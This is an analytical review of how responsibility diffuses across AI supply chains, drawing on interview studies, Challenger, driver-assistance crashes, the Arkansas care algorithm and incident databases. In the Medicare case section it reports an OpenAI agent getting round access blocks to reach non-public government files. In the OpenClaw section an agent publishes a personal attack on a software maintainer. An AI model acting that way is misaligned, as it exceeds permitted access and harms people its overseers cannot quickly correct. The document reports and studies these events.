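### Seeing one or two steps

Cobbe and colleagues attribute this ignorance to the structure of the supply chain. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point, often only a step or two away, beyond which a firm cannot see who else is involved. Even when the parties know of each other, the firm that trained a model may not know how customers use it, and customers usually cannot inspect the model or its training records. They argue that in many cases nobody knows enough about both the model and its use to assess the risk.

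Providers and their customers also have unequal power. A small customer may rely on one provider for the central function of its product, while losing that customer would hardly affect the provider. The provider can therefore set the terms, change or withdraw the service, and disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use it.

This argument is conceptual and has no data of its own, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides data that can test parts of it. The researchers searched for news of deals and partnerships, starting from 36 providers of AI models, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. After filtering, the map covered November 2022 to October 2026 and contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, with a relationship counted again in each month it appeared. Of 50 relationships the researchers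 checked by hand, 45 were correct in every detail, one had a wrong detail, and four had sources they could not check.

| Claim about AI supply chains | What the map shows | How good a test it is |
|---|---|---|
| A few large providers hold central positions | The best-connected tenth of companies have about 80% of the links between companies | Weak, because the search started from large providers and counts frequently reported deals many times |
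| One firm can hold several roles | Nvidia, for example, both invested in the developer xAI and supplied its chips | Good |
| Chains change, but some pairs of firms stay together | Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months | Fair, although this is the most persistent pair |
| Firms cannot see more than a step or two | Anyone can trace long chains of named organisations in seconds | Partial, because the map contains names and deals but not test results |
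| No one knows enough about both the model and its use | Nothing | None |

The map does let outsiders easily find indirect links between firms, such as the Microsoft licence that gave ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, access to OpenAI's models. A firm therefore has less reason to say that it cannot find out who supplies its supplier.

About 80% of the links rest on a single document. Private deals are missing, so a small vendor and an eye clinic would probably not appear at all. Links between organisations also don't show the supply chain of a particular product. Even if the model firm supplies the vendor and the vendor supplies the clinic, the clinic's tool may contain a model from another source. The clinic would have to ask the vendor which model the tool uses and how it performs on dim photographs.

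### A warning that stopped halfway

Warnings can also get lost in a chain where everyone knows the other parties and has formal duties to report to them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket joint because its rubber rings failed to seal in the cold.

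Engineers had found damage to these rings after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough margin and classed the risk as acceptable. The next safe landing then seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan's term for this gradual change in what people accept is the "normalisation of deviance".

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying if the rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature in any previous launch. The forecast was far below that. Managers at the NASA centre in charge of the boosters challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then discussed it among themselves and withdrew the objection. The senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the objection.

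Vaughan argues that the NASA managers broke no rule by not passing the argument on. The contractor's final advice was to launch, so they regarded the matter as closed, with nothing to report. Each level of the organisation reported its conclusions to the level above, but not its doubts. The presidential commission that investigated the accident was harsher, and criticised a tendency among managers at that centre to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards.

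An accuracy figure passed from a model firm to a vendor can also omit the concerns behind it. The vendor sees "94% accurate" but not the engineer's note that the dim photographs looked worrying. Requiring people to report serious objections, even withdrawn ones, would address this failure, but clarifying who does what would not.

The case shows how information can get lost, but not how often this leads to disaster. Before Challenger, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions with much the same organisation and had not lost a crew. Vaughan also chose the case because it ended badly, so some decisions may look careless only in hindsight.

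### Two sides of a handover

The translation engineer relied on the client who would deploy his work. Gao and colleagues spoke to people who received models, data or services from other companies, and half of them relied on those suppliers to have taken precautions. One said of using models from Meta, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

If these attitudes are common, some hazards will go unchecked because supplier and customer each expect the other to check for them, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Customers who trust a careful supplier may come to no harm. But nobody has interviewed both sides of the same handover, so researchers do not know how often customers trust a supplier who has left the checking to them.

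Customers who want to check a model also face practical obstacles. Gao and colleagues surveyed 86 developers, who scored poor documentation and staff shortages highest among the challenges they faced (both 4.26 out of 5). Only five of the 16 interviewees described studying information about a model's risks as part of their work, and three described examining the data behind it.

The survey respondents rated irresponsible or unintended use as the least important of eight concerns, yet it was a factor in 31% of the 874 public incident reports that Gao and colleagues examined. The mismatch is modest, because the developers considered nearly everything important, with scores ranging only from 4.21 to 4.56 out of 5. Public reports are also more likely to cover harms that users can see than faults in data that only a developer would notice.

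Many of the people in these studies benefit from a narrow definition of their duties. An engineer who is responsible only for their own module has less work and is accountable for less. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees described disclaimers as a way to bypass responsibility. An engineer whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed said AI developers could claim, "I am just using someone else's component", like an aircraft maker blaming a supplier. Hopkins and colleagues argue that the haphazard growth of AI supply chains has led to assumptions of minimal responsibility, which benefit the more powerful parties.

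Some of Widder and Nafus's participants thought that a reputation for responsible AI would win customers, which gives firms a reason to exaggerate their care. Others wanted more responsibility. One wanted to know where people used his software and for what purpose. Another agreed with his company's decision to cancel two large contracts on ethical grounds, but regretted learning of it only from an announcement.

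Researchers could check such statements against test logs, emails and records of who approved what. Vaughan had access to a large archive from the accident investigation, but AI firms seldom open their records, so most of this evidence is what people chose to say.

Widder and Nafus suggest that firms could pass a model card along with the model, each adding what it learns. At the eye clinic, the vendor might add that the tool works badly with one make of camera. They also suggest that customers should routinely question their suppliers, as buyers of physical goods do. Neither practice would reveal what people are unwilling to put in writing, and a start-up looking for investors has a strong reason not to list its product's weaknesses.

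### Feeling accountable for free work

Volunteers write much of the software that AI systems run on, and they have no employer who could punish them for faults. For *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability*, Bartsch, Lother and colleagues interviewed 26 contributors to popular open-source AI projects, 16 of whom contributed only in their free time. Of the 70 most popular projects, 56 used one of two standard licences that offer the code "as is" and exclude liability. Many contributors paid little attention to licences, but all held that the people who build products with the code are responsible for how they use it.

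Even so, many felt accountable for the code itself. They felt more accountable if they were paid, if future employers might look at their work, and if many other projects depended on it. One said that every mistake he made in a widely used project could waste hundreds of hours of other people's time.

This differs from what research on diffusion of responsibility might suggest, since widely used projects tend to have many contributors and each could easily leave the checking to the rest. But open-source projects publicly record who made each change, and people loaf less on a shared task when others can tell who did what.

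The contributors said that feeling accountable made them test more carefully and fix reported bugs. It also made them less willing to take part, because it turned a hobby into something like an unpaid job. One project maintainer said that if contributors had to answer for everything they published, "nobody would make open source work".

Bartsch and colleagues did not inspect anyone's code, so the improvement in quality is the contributors' own estimate. The students who searched circuit boards after a robot had searched them also believed they had done a very good job. The warning that volunteers would leave also deserves some scepticism, because it comes from people who benefit from having no liability. It is plausible, though, because a volunteer can stop at any time without losing income.

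Stricter duties could drive away volunteers who would have repaired faults, so the software as a whole could become less safe even if each change became safer. Paying contributors might ease this trade-off. People who worked on open-source software as employees accepted more accountability, and one contributor said that users cannot expect both the code and accountability for free.

### Conditions that effort cannot remove

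Nguyen and colleagues are more pessimistic than the other researchers. They describe 20 conditions that defeat any effort to hold someone accountable. Their 27 interviewees were 13 people with technical jobs, seven legal experts and seven people who study or advise on AI in society. The interviews came from a broader project on accountability, and one researcher sorted the relevant passages by condition.

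Interviewees discussed unclear or conflicting law most, in 38 of the 248 passages. Responsibility spread within an organisation came up in 23 passages, and responsibility spread between organisations in 24. These figures measure how much the interviewees said about a subject, not how common the problem is in AI firms.

The central claim is partly true by definition, because it covers only effort within the existing arrangement, and any effort that succeeded would have changed that arrangement. Asking how big a change each condition requires is more useful, and the paper's discussion places the conditions on such a scale.

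In the easier cases, where too many people in an organisation share a duty, the organisation can use existing methods to assign it clearly and record who did what. This counts against the claim that effort makes no difference. Harder cases would need new rules or incentives, such as penalties larger than the profit from ignoring a standard. These changes are possible, but firms that benefit from the present arrangement have reason to oppose them.

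Some conditions that diffuse responsibility would remain after any reform, because an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. These conditions matter less for safety than they might seem to. One interviewee observed that if a dog bites you, you sue the owner and not the dog. Holding the owner responsible fails only if nobody can find the owner, as happened for more than a week with the OpenClaw agent.

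Nguyen and colleagues also describe how the conditions reinforce one another. When several firms share a system, for instance, faults become harder to trace, and each firm has more opportunity to blame the others. The researchers included a link between two kinds of condition if at least three passages described it. The links are therefore well-supported accounts of what practitioners and scholars believe, but nobody has measured their strength.

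In 20 passages, interviewees described people who build or operate AI systems without knowing about, or ever using, the standards that apply to them. This is the study's most practical finding, and the 15 academic papers in the study did not mention it. Even a standard that assigns duties clearly cannot guide someone who has never heard of it. Training could fix that without any new law, although engineers would still need the time and authority to follow the standard.

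## Case reports: who knew, who could act and who answered

Case reports can sometimes show whether a narrow view of the job led to a particular harm, which interviews cannot, because investigators and courts have asked what each party knew and could have done. The five cases below range from a single company that held every role to a chain in which nobody could find the user.

The records of these cases were made for different purposes. Accident investigators look for anything that made a crash more likely, without assigning blame. A criminal court decides only whether the defendant committed the crime charged. A civil jury may divide responsibility into percentages. Companies choose what to disclose, often while they still face claims. As with Challenger, all five cases became well known because something went badly wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often unclear duties lead to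 harm.

| Case | What the AI system did wrong | Who knew of the hazard | Who could have stopped it | Would clearer duties have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | Did not recognise a pedestrian in time | Uber had warnings about its test drivers | The driver and Uber | Probably, for the supervisors; the driver's duty was already clear |
| Tesla Autopilot crash, 2019 | Steered on past the end of a road | Tesla and a federal safety board | The driver, Tesla and the regulator | Probably not; technical limits would have done more |
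| Arkansas care hours, from 2016 | Miscalculated people's entitlement to care | People who lost hours knew something was wrong, but not what | The agency, the vendor and the designers | Very probably |
| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Got round blocks on a government website | OpenAI, by mid-August | OpenAI | The breach, probably not; the late warning, yes |
| OpenClaw agent, 2026 | Published an attack on a software maintainer | Nobody is known to have foreseen it | The agent's user | Possibly, if the user had expected to be identified |

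### A test driver on her phone

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software, with a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report.

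| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software registers that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the car starts to slow |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
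| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. The engineers had added a delay before braking because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason, and they relied on the driver to act in the meantime. By a rough calculation, full braking starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed to less than 20 mph.

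Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17.

Vasquez's duty was very clear, because Uber employed her to watch the road and banned drivers from using phones in a moving car. The NTSB found that she had been streaming a television show on her own phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before impact. But her lawyers said she had only been listening to the show and had been reading work messages on a company device.

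The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said the contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It added that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona had not overseen the testing properly.

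Uber had good reason to expect a lapse like this one. It had put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut the crew to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. The self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2018 that Robbie Miller, an operations manager, had emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that the test cars were having too many accidents and that some drivers were poorly trained.

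Only the driver, Vasquez, was prosecuted. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of Herzberg's death. When the company resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and left Volvo's braking system on.

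The case only partly fits Elish's term "moral crumple zone", because the term describes a person with little control and Vasquez could have braked at any moment. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez was at fault and the company also contributed to the crash, although no court ruled on the company's role.

Uber both developed the system and deployed it, so this is not a straightforward case of diffusion between firms. Within Uber, however, several decisions depended on the driver, Vasquez. Because she was there, the engineers could accept a pause before braking and the company could do without Volvo's automatic braking. Uber then removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking at a phone. Each decision might have been tolerable if she had been as reliable as the people making it assumed, but nobody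 had the job of checking whether she was. Telling Vasquez again to watch the road would have changed little. A supervisor with the duty to review the footage each week, and the power to take a driver off the road, would quite likely have stopped her before the crash in March.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

Tesla's customers supervise its Autopilot system without pay, training or a manager. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must stay ready to take over. Hoffmann describes this as being "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", because the system acts without waiting for approval and the driver has to notice when to step in. People are bad at watching passively for long periods.

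The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. One of its 2022 findings resembles the circuit-board experiment. In eleven crashes with detailed records, no driver tried to avoid the collision between five and two seconds before it happened. Yet nine of the eleven cars had issued no alert about the driver's attention before the last minute of the journey, and four of those nine had issued none at all. Most of these drivers had been satisfying Tesla's check, which detected slight pressure on the steering wheel but not whether they were watching the road.

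Hoffmann stresses another of the regulator's findings, that Autopilot often disengaged less than a second before impact, too late for any driver to respond usefully. But in the crashes with video, the emergency vehicles would have been visible for eight seconds on average, so an attentive driver would have had a chance to act long before the handover. The late handover matters more for the statistics and for blame, because it can make the driver appear to have been in control at impact.

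NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. The agency concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". Tesla disagreed with the analysis but had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update with stronger alerts. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the update was good enough, partly because owners had to opt in to some of it and could easily reverse it.

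Tesla had heard a similar criticism six years before the recall. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to detect driver inattention. Five replied, but according to the NTSB, Tesla had still not formally responded by early 2020. The NTSB had identified the problem but could only recommend changes, while NHTSA could force a recall, which is the split between knowledge and power that Thompson described. We can't say that NHTSA failed to act because it thought the NTSB would, but in the meantime drivers kept using the system on roads it was not designed for.

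In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla toward the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. Autopilot was steering, but McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which stopped the system from braking. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The collision killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

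McGee, the driver, settled with the families. Their claim against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami, which on 1 August 2025 found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Those percentages divided only the compensatory damages, which the jury set at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish conduct and deter others from repeating it. Tesla owed about $243 million in total, almost twice the full compensatory damages, even though it had the smaller share of the responsibility.

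Tesla called the verdict wrong. It said that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. It announced an appeal and asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but she refused in February 2026.

McGee knew he was supposed to supervise the car, and he admitted at trial that he had trusted the technology too much. A clearer statement of his duty would probably have made no difference. Software that refused to engage on that road might have helped, because he would have known he was doing the driving, but he might have dropped his phone anyway. The jury blamed both McGee and Tesla. McGee neglected a clear duty, and Tesla sold a system that made neglect easy, after a safety board had described the problem.

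Vasquez and McGee made much the same mistake, but the courts handled the companies involved very differently. A civil jury could weigh the driver and the company side by side, whereas the Arizona criminal case tried only the driver. This difference may have affected how much blame each driver received, since people in experiments by Carro and Lagnado blamed the user less once the story mentioned the developer. The two cases can't test that idea, however, because they came from different kinds of court and Vasquez was a paid professional.

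### The care hours nobody checked

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled people in a programme under Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. An assessor asked each person a long list of questions, and the software calculated an allowance of hours from the answers. Many people lost much of their care, although Hoffmann notes that their health and needs had often not changed since the previous year's assessment. Colin Lecher, who investigated the case for The Verge in 2018, described a woman with cerebral palsy whose allowance fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

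Some of the cuts were intended results of the new formula, and others were mistakes. The software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, which led to incorrect calculations for more than 19% of people in the programme. According to Hoffmann, neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors, despite continuing complaints, until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

At least three organisations contributed to the calculation. An international group of researchers had designed the method, a software company had written a program based on it, and the state's Department of Human Services used the program to set people's hours. Lecher found that the company had used a version of the method that left out diabetes problems. The company's president said that, as far as the company knew, it was doing this the right way, but he accepted that the cerebral palsy mistake was the company's.

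Lecher also asked Brant Fries, who led the design of the method, whether his group ought to explain to people how it worked. Fries said they probably should, then added, "Yeah, I also should probably dust under my bed." He later clarified that he thought whoever put the system into use should explain it. The agency struggled to explain the results in court. Few public statements come as close to diffusion of responsibility as Fries's, but he was talking about explanation, not testing, and he was answering a reporter after the harm had occurred.

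The errors would have been easy to find. If 19% of allowances were wrong, a random sample of ten would include at least one error about 88% of the time, and a sample of twenty about 98% of the time. In a few days, someone could have worked out twenty allowances by hand from the designers' instructions and compared them with the program's answers. The check would have needed some cooperation, because the designers understood the method, the company had the code and the agency had the cases.

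The complaints were a second chance to catch the fault. An assessor who saw a client's hours fall by nearly half could not trace the reason, and the new system no longer let her set the hours by her own judgement. Clients could appeal, but each appeal concerned only one person's allowance. To find the fault, someone had to notice that complaints came disproportionately from people with the same two conditions, and then look at the code. Reviewers in the English-test case also looked at one recording at a time, and nobody acted on the overall rate.

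The state courts eventually stopped Arkansas from using the algorithm because the agency had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. Since the ruling was about procedure, it left open which organisation should have tested the calculation. The litigation was still a form of accountability in Bovens's sense, because it made the agency and the company answer questions that they had not asked themselves.

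Another reading is that the agency neglected a clear duty. It ran the programme and always had to give people the care they were entitled to, whoever wrote the software. It also had less reason to investigate errors that mostly reduced hours than errors that raised spending. Both readings can be true, because the agency's general duty was clear but nobody seems to have been responsible for the specific task of comparing the software with the method. Of the five cases, this one best supports diffusion as a contributing cause, since the comparison would have taken little effort, several parties could have helped with it, and assigning it to one of them would very probably have exposed the errors before the software reached the public.

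### Eighty-four days before the warning

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so it was clear whose agent it was. The events leading up to the breach are therefore of little help in understanding shared responsibility, but the response to it is more useful.

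The Australian government gave its first full account in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), held in New York on 24 September. OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. The agent was repeatedly blocked but found a way around the blocks, and reached both public and non-public files on a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agent also wrote files to an internal server. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence that anyone's personal information had been affected, though the investigation was continuing.

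OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and that it should have handled its response better. In its original notice, the company told Services Australia that it had found no sign that the model had accessed patient records or gained lasting access. It later named four agencies whose systems its models had reached (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026).

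Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more exact chronology, based on documents released to parliament. The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different government health body. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

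The 98 days between the breach and the prime minister's announcement divide into three periods.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 days | OpenAI and, increasingly, the government |

During the longest period, no notification rule could have helped, because OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done. A retrospective review found the breach, so either nobody was watching the run or whoever was watching missed it. OpenAI could have prevented the harm at this stage by restricting the agent's internet access or by monitoring it with real-time alarms, both of which were OpenAI's responsibility.

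In the second period, OpenAI knew that its agent had found a weakness in the portal but had not yet told Services Australia. The weakness was still there, and a criminal might have found it too. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. This explanation may be sincere, but waiting for a complete account delayed the one fact the agency needed to repair its site. If a rule had required notice within, say, three days of discovery, the email would have arrived by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

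The company also sent its notice to an address Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began verifying the weakness on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday and reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the company's email had offered a briefing.

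This chain of messages is closer to diffusion of responsibility than the breach itself. The subject of the email was a "security vulnerability", and the staff handled it with the care and speed they would presumably give any report of a weak website. A report of a flaw belongs with a technical team, but news that a foreign company's AI agent has already broken into a government system also concerns ministers, and possibly the police. No single step was outrageous, but the message took more than a week to reach somebody who could see it as an event of national importance.

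Albanese called the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable, and OpenAI did not contest this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers in October, where the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The responsible party came forward, apologised and answered questions in public, which is fairly good accountability after the event, but it did not help the agency during the 29 days in August and September when a short message would have been useful.

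The government's own inquiry, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), covered the duties of AI companies and how agencies escalate reports and share information. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. One was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This suggests that no such duty clearly applied in June.

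The breach resulted mainly from the model's behaviour and weak controls at one company. No one has reported that the researchers asked the agent to break in, and a clearer split of duties between OpenAI and Services Australia would not have stopped it. Unclear duties did make the aftermath worse by leaving a known weakness in place for longer. No one else is known to have exploited the weakness, so the added harm may have been small. The added risk was larger, and a company that discovers a more dangerous breach next time could respond just as slowly.

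Australia knew whom to contact, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that legal experts are unsure who would be responsible if one company built a rogue agent's model and another used the agent.

### An agent whose user nobody could find

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an account that turned out to be an AI agent. The project required a human who understood the change to take part in any contribution. The agent, built with OpenClaw, then wrote and published a personal attack on Shambaugh, who had no one to call about it.

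People run OpenClaw on their own computers with a language model from a company such as OpenAI. This agent had a blog, an X profile and an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, all under a humanlike identity. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this identity came from the software's default settings, not from any special effort by the user to deceive. OpenClaw's standard template states that the agent is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent.

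The user may not have known what the agent was going to publish, whereas researchers who study fake social media accounts usually assume that a hidden person is using the account to say something. According to Shambaugh, the user eventually came forward anonymously, described the agent as a social experiment and denied having ordered the attack or read it before it went online. Nobody has been able to verify these claims, and the user has a strong interest in denying intent, but the claims are consistent with how such agents work.

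If the account is true, the agent made the attack without anyone requesting it, and its user could easily have prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the agent went from a rejected contribution to a published attack faster than anyone could have intervened. However, a user who required the agent to ask before publishing anything would have had as long as they liked to read the draft.

Other parties were less directly involved. Hundreds of people have contributed to OpenClaw, and its licence disclaims all liability. The company that supplied the language model had no part in running the agent. The project cannot centrally turn off an agent on someone else's computer, and users do not have to register. Nguyen and colleagues count five layers in this supply chain. They detected 17 of the 20 conditions they looked for, including diffusion of responsibility within and between organisations.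 They add that OpenClaw is the most autonomous agent system with public documentation, so the high number of conditions may partly reflect the choice of case.

The number of layers does not prove that diffusion caused the attack. The developers made decisions that mattered, such as setting the default personality and not requiring approval before publishing, and a firm that expected to answer for the results might have chosen differently. But there is no sign that the user held back from supervising the agent because the developers might be doing it, or that the developers thought the model company was. The more obvious problem is that the user could deploy the agent without expecting to be identified, which weakens the reason to be careful even when one user bears the entire duty.

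This is also why the case is a weak example of a responsibility gap. Matthias's argument requires that nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible for the harm. Someone chose to start this agent, gave it public accounts and left it alone, so that person was responsible even though they could not be identified at first. If Shambaugh had known who they were, he could have asked them to take down the post and stop the agent. Instead, the agent published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

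Some readers blamed Shambaugh. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. Most of those were in discussions that linked to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the original exchange. People who read the agent's version first saw a humanlike author's complaint against a named person, with no sign of a user who might have to explain it.

A requirement to identify the user might have prevented the attack, because a person who expected to answer for the agent would have had reason to check what it published. It would certainly have made the harm quicker to repair. But it might equally have had no effect on a user who was careless, or who thought that an agent meant to fix scientific software was harmless. In that case, an approval step switched on by default would have protected Shambaugh better than any assignment of responsibility, because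 it works even if users never think about their duties.

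## Incident records: how responsibility failures compare with model errors

Few AI failures lead to a formal investigation or a trial, but volunteers and international bodies have collected thousands of shorter accounts, mostly from the news. One of the largest collections, the AI Incident Database, listed more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to Hoffmann. Researchers have sorted many of these accounts by cause, so it should be possible to compare harm from model errors with harm from people failing to carry out a duty.

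Three sets of records differ widely on how responsibility failures compare with model errors. Hoffmann drew 200 incidents at random from the database and linked each to one or more of six mechanisms of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigned a single main cause to each of 1,331 incidents involving children. The third set comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires manufacturers and hospitals to report injuries and dangerous malfunctions involving medical devices. Its records from January 2015 to October 2021 include 266 reports about devices that use machine learning.

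| Records | Put down to the AI system or device | Everything else | Causes per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random incidents (Hoffmann) | 45% | 56% involved no AI failure | One or more |
| 1,331 incidents involving children (Jiao and colleagues) | 15% | 59% deployment or governance, 22% misuse, 4% privacy | One |
| 266 US medical device reports | 93% | 7% problems with use | One |

Taken at face value, the incident records show technology as the main cause of nearly all incidents in hospitals but very few incidents involving children. Most of this difference comes from the kinds of incidents each category includes.

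### Scanners, algorithms and users

The 93% figure is the most misleading because a "device problem" is anything wrong with the machine, including a mechanical fault. One model of mammography scanner accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. Typical faults were an arm that moved without a command, a compression plate that came loose or a scan that stopped halfway. In 203 reports, a device failed to capture any data, mostly because of mechanical faults. Algorithm errors, in which the software processed the data wrongly, were the main cause of only 25 events.

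Of the 18 problems with use, 11 were mistakes in operating the device, such as choosing the wrong settings or positioning a patient badly. In the other seven, people used the device for something it was not meant to do or ignored part of its instructions. The closest comparison between model errors and human errors is therefore 25 to 18, not 248 to 18.

The reports also record whether anyone was hurt.

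| Main problem | Reports | Reports of actual harm | Share that involved harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the device | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| The device itself | 248 | 33 | 13% |

Problems with use were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm. They made up 7% of all reports but 23% of the harmful events (10 of 43). With so few cases, the 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 13% to 38%.

The reporting rules may explain part of the ratio. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and they must report a malfunction that could hurt someone even if it did not. Many harmless device faults therefore enter the records, but manufacturers probably never hear about most harmless slips by clinicians. Human errors could look more dangerous than they are because the harmless ones go unreported.

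Responsibility for these failures is also debatable. In five of the reports, a person had a heart attack but their home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor detects irregular heartbeats but cannot detect heart attacks, as its label states. At least one of the five people delayed seeking care because of the reading. The manufacturer attributed these events to the users, but a company that sells heart monitors to the public can expect frightened people with chest pain to use them.

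Another report is closer to diffusion of responsibility. Someone planning a patient's radiotherapy from home, on a laptop with a small screen, accidentally moved the target area. The reviewer who should have caught the error approved the plan, and the patient received a treatment aimed at the wrong place. The event counts as a user's mistake. It is unclear from the record whether the reviewer was relying on the planner, was short of time or simply overlooked the change.

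### An AI failure can contain a human one

Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents (about 45%) to AI failures, by far the largest category. As an estimate for the whole database, that share has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. She defines an AI failure broadly, as an error, a malfunction, declining performance or biased output.

Her main examples of AI failures include the Arkansas care algorithm. The software was wrong, but nobody checked it, so the case is also among the best evidence that diffused responsibility contributes to harm. A count of AI failures therefore includes an unknown number of cases in which somebody could easily have caught the error. Hoffmann similarly writes that when an AI system fails in ordinary use, either the available methods of testing and managing risk are not good enough, or developers and deployers are not applying them properly.

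The other 111 incidents cannot all be counted as failures of responsibility either. In 48 of the 200, somebody did harm on purpose, but the available information did not show whether they had misused an ordinary model or used one built to do harm. A fraudster who clones a voice knows that they are responsible for the fraud. Other incidents are what Hoffmann calls integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage where it is used. Chicago's police introduced ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound, and it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, so officers arrived later at emergency calls from the public. The police department was clearly in charge of its own officers, so the harm did not depend on confusion about duties.

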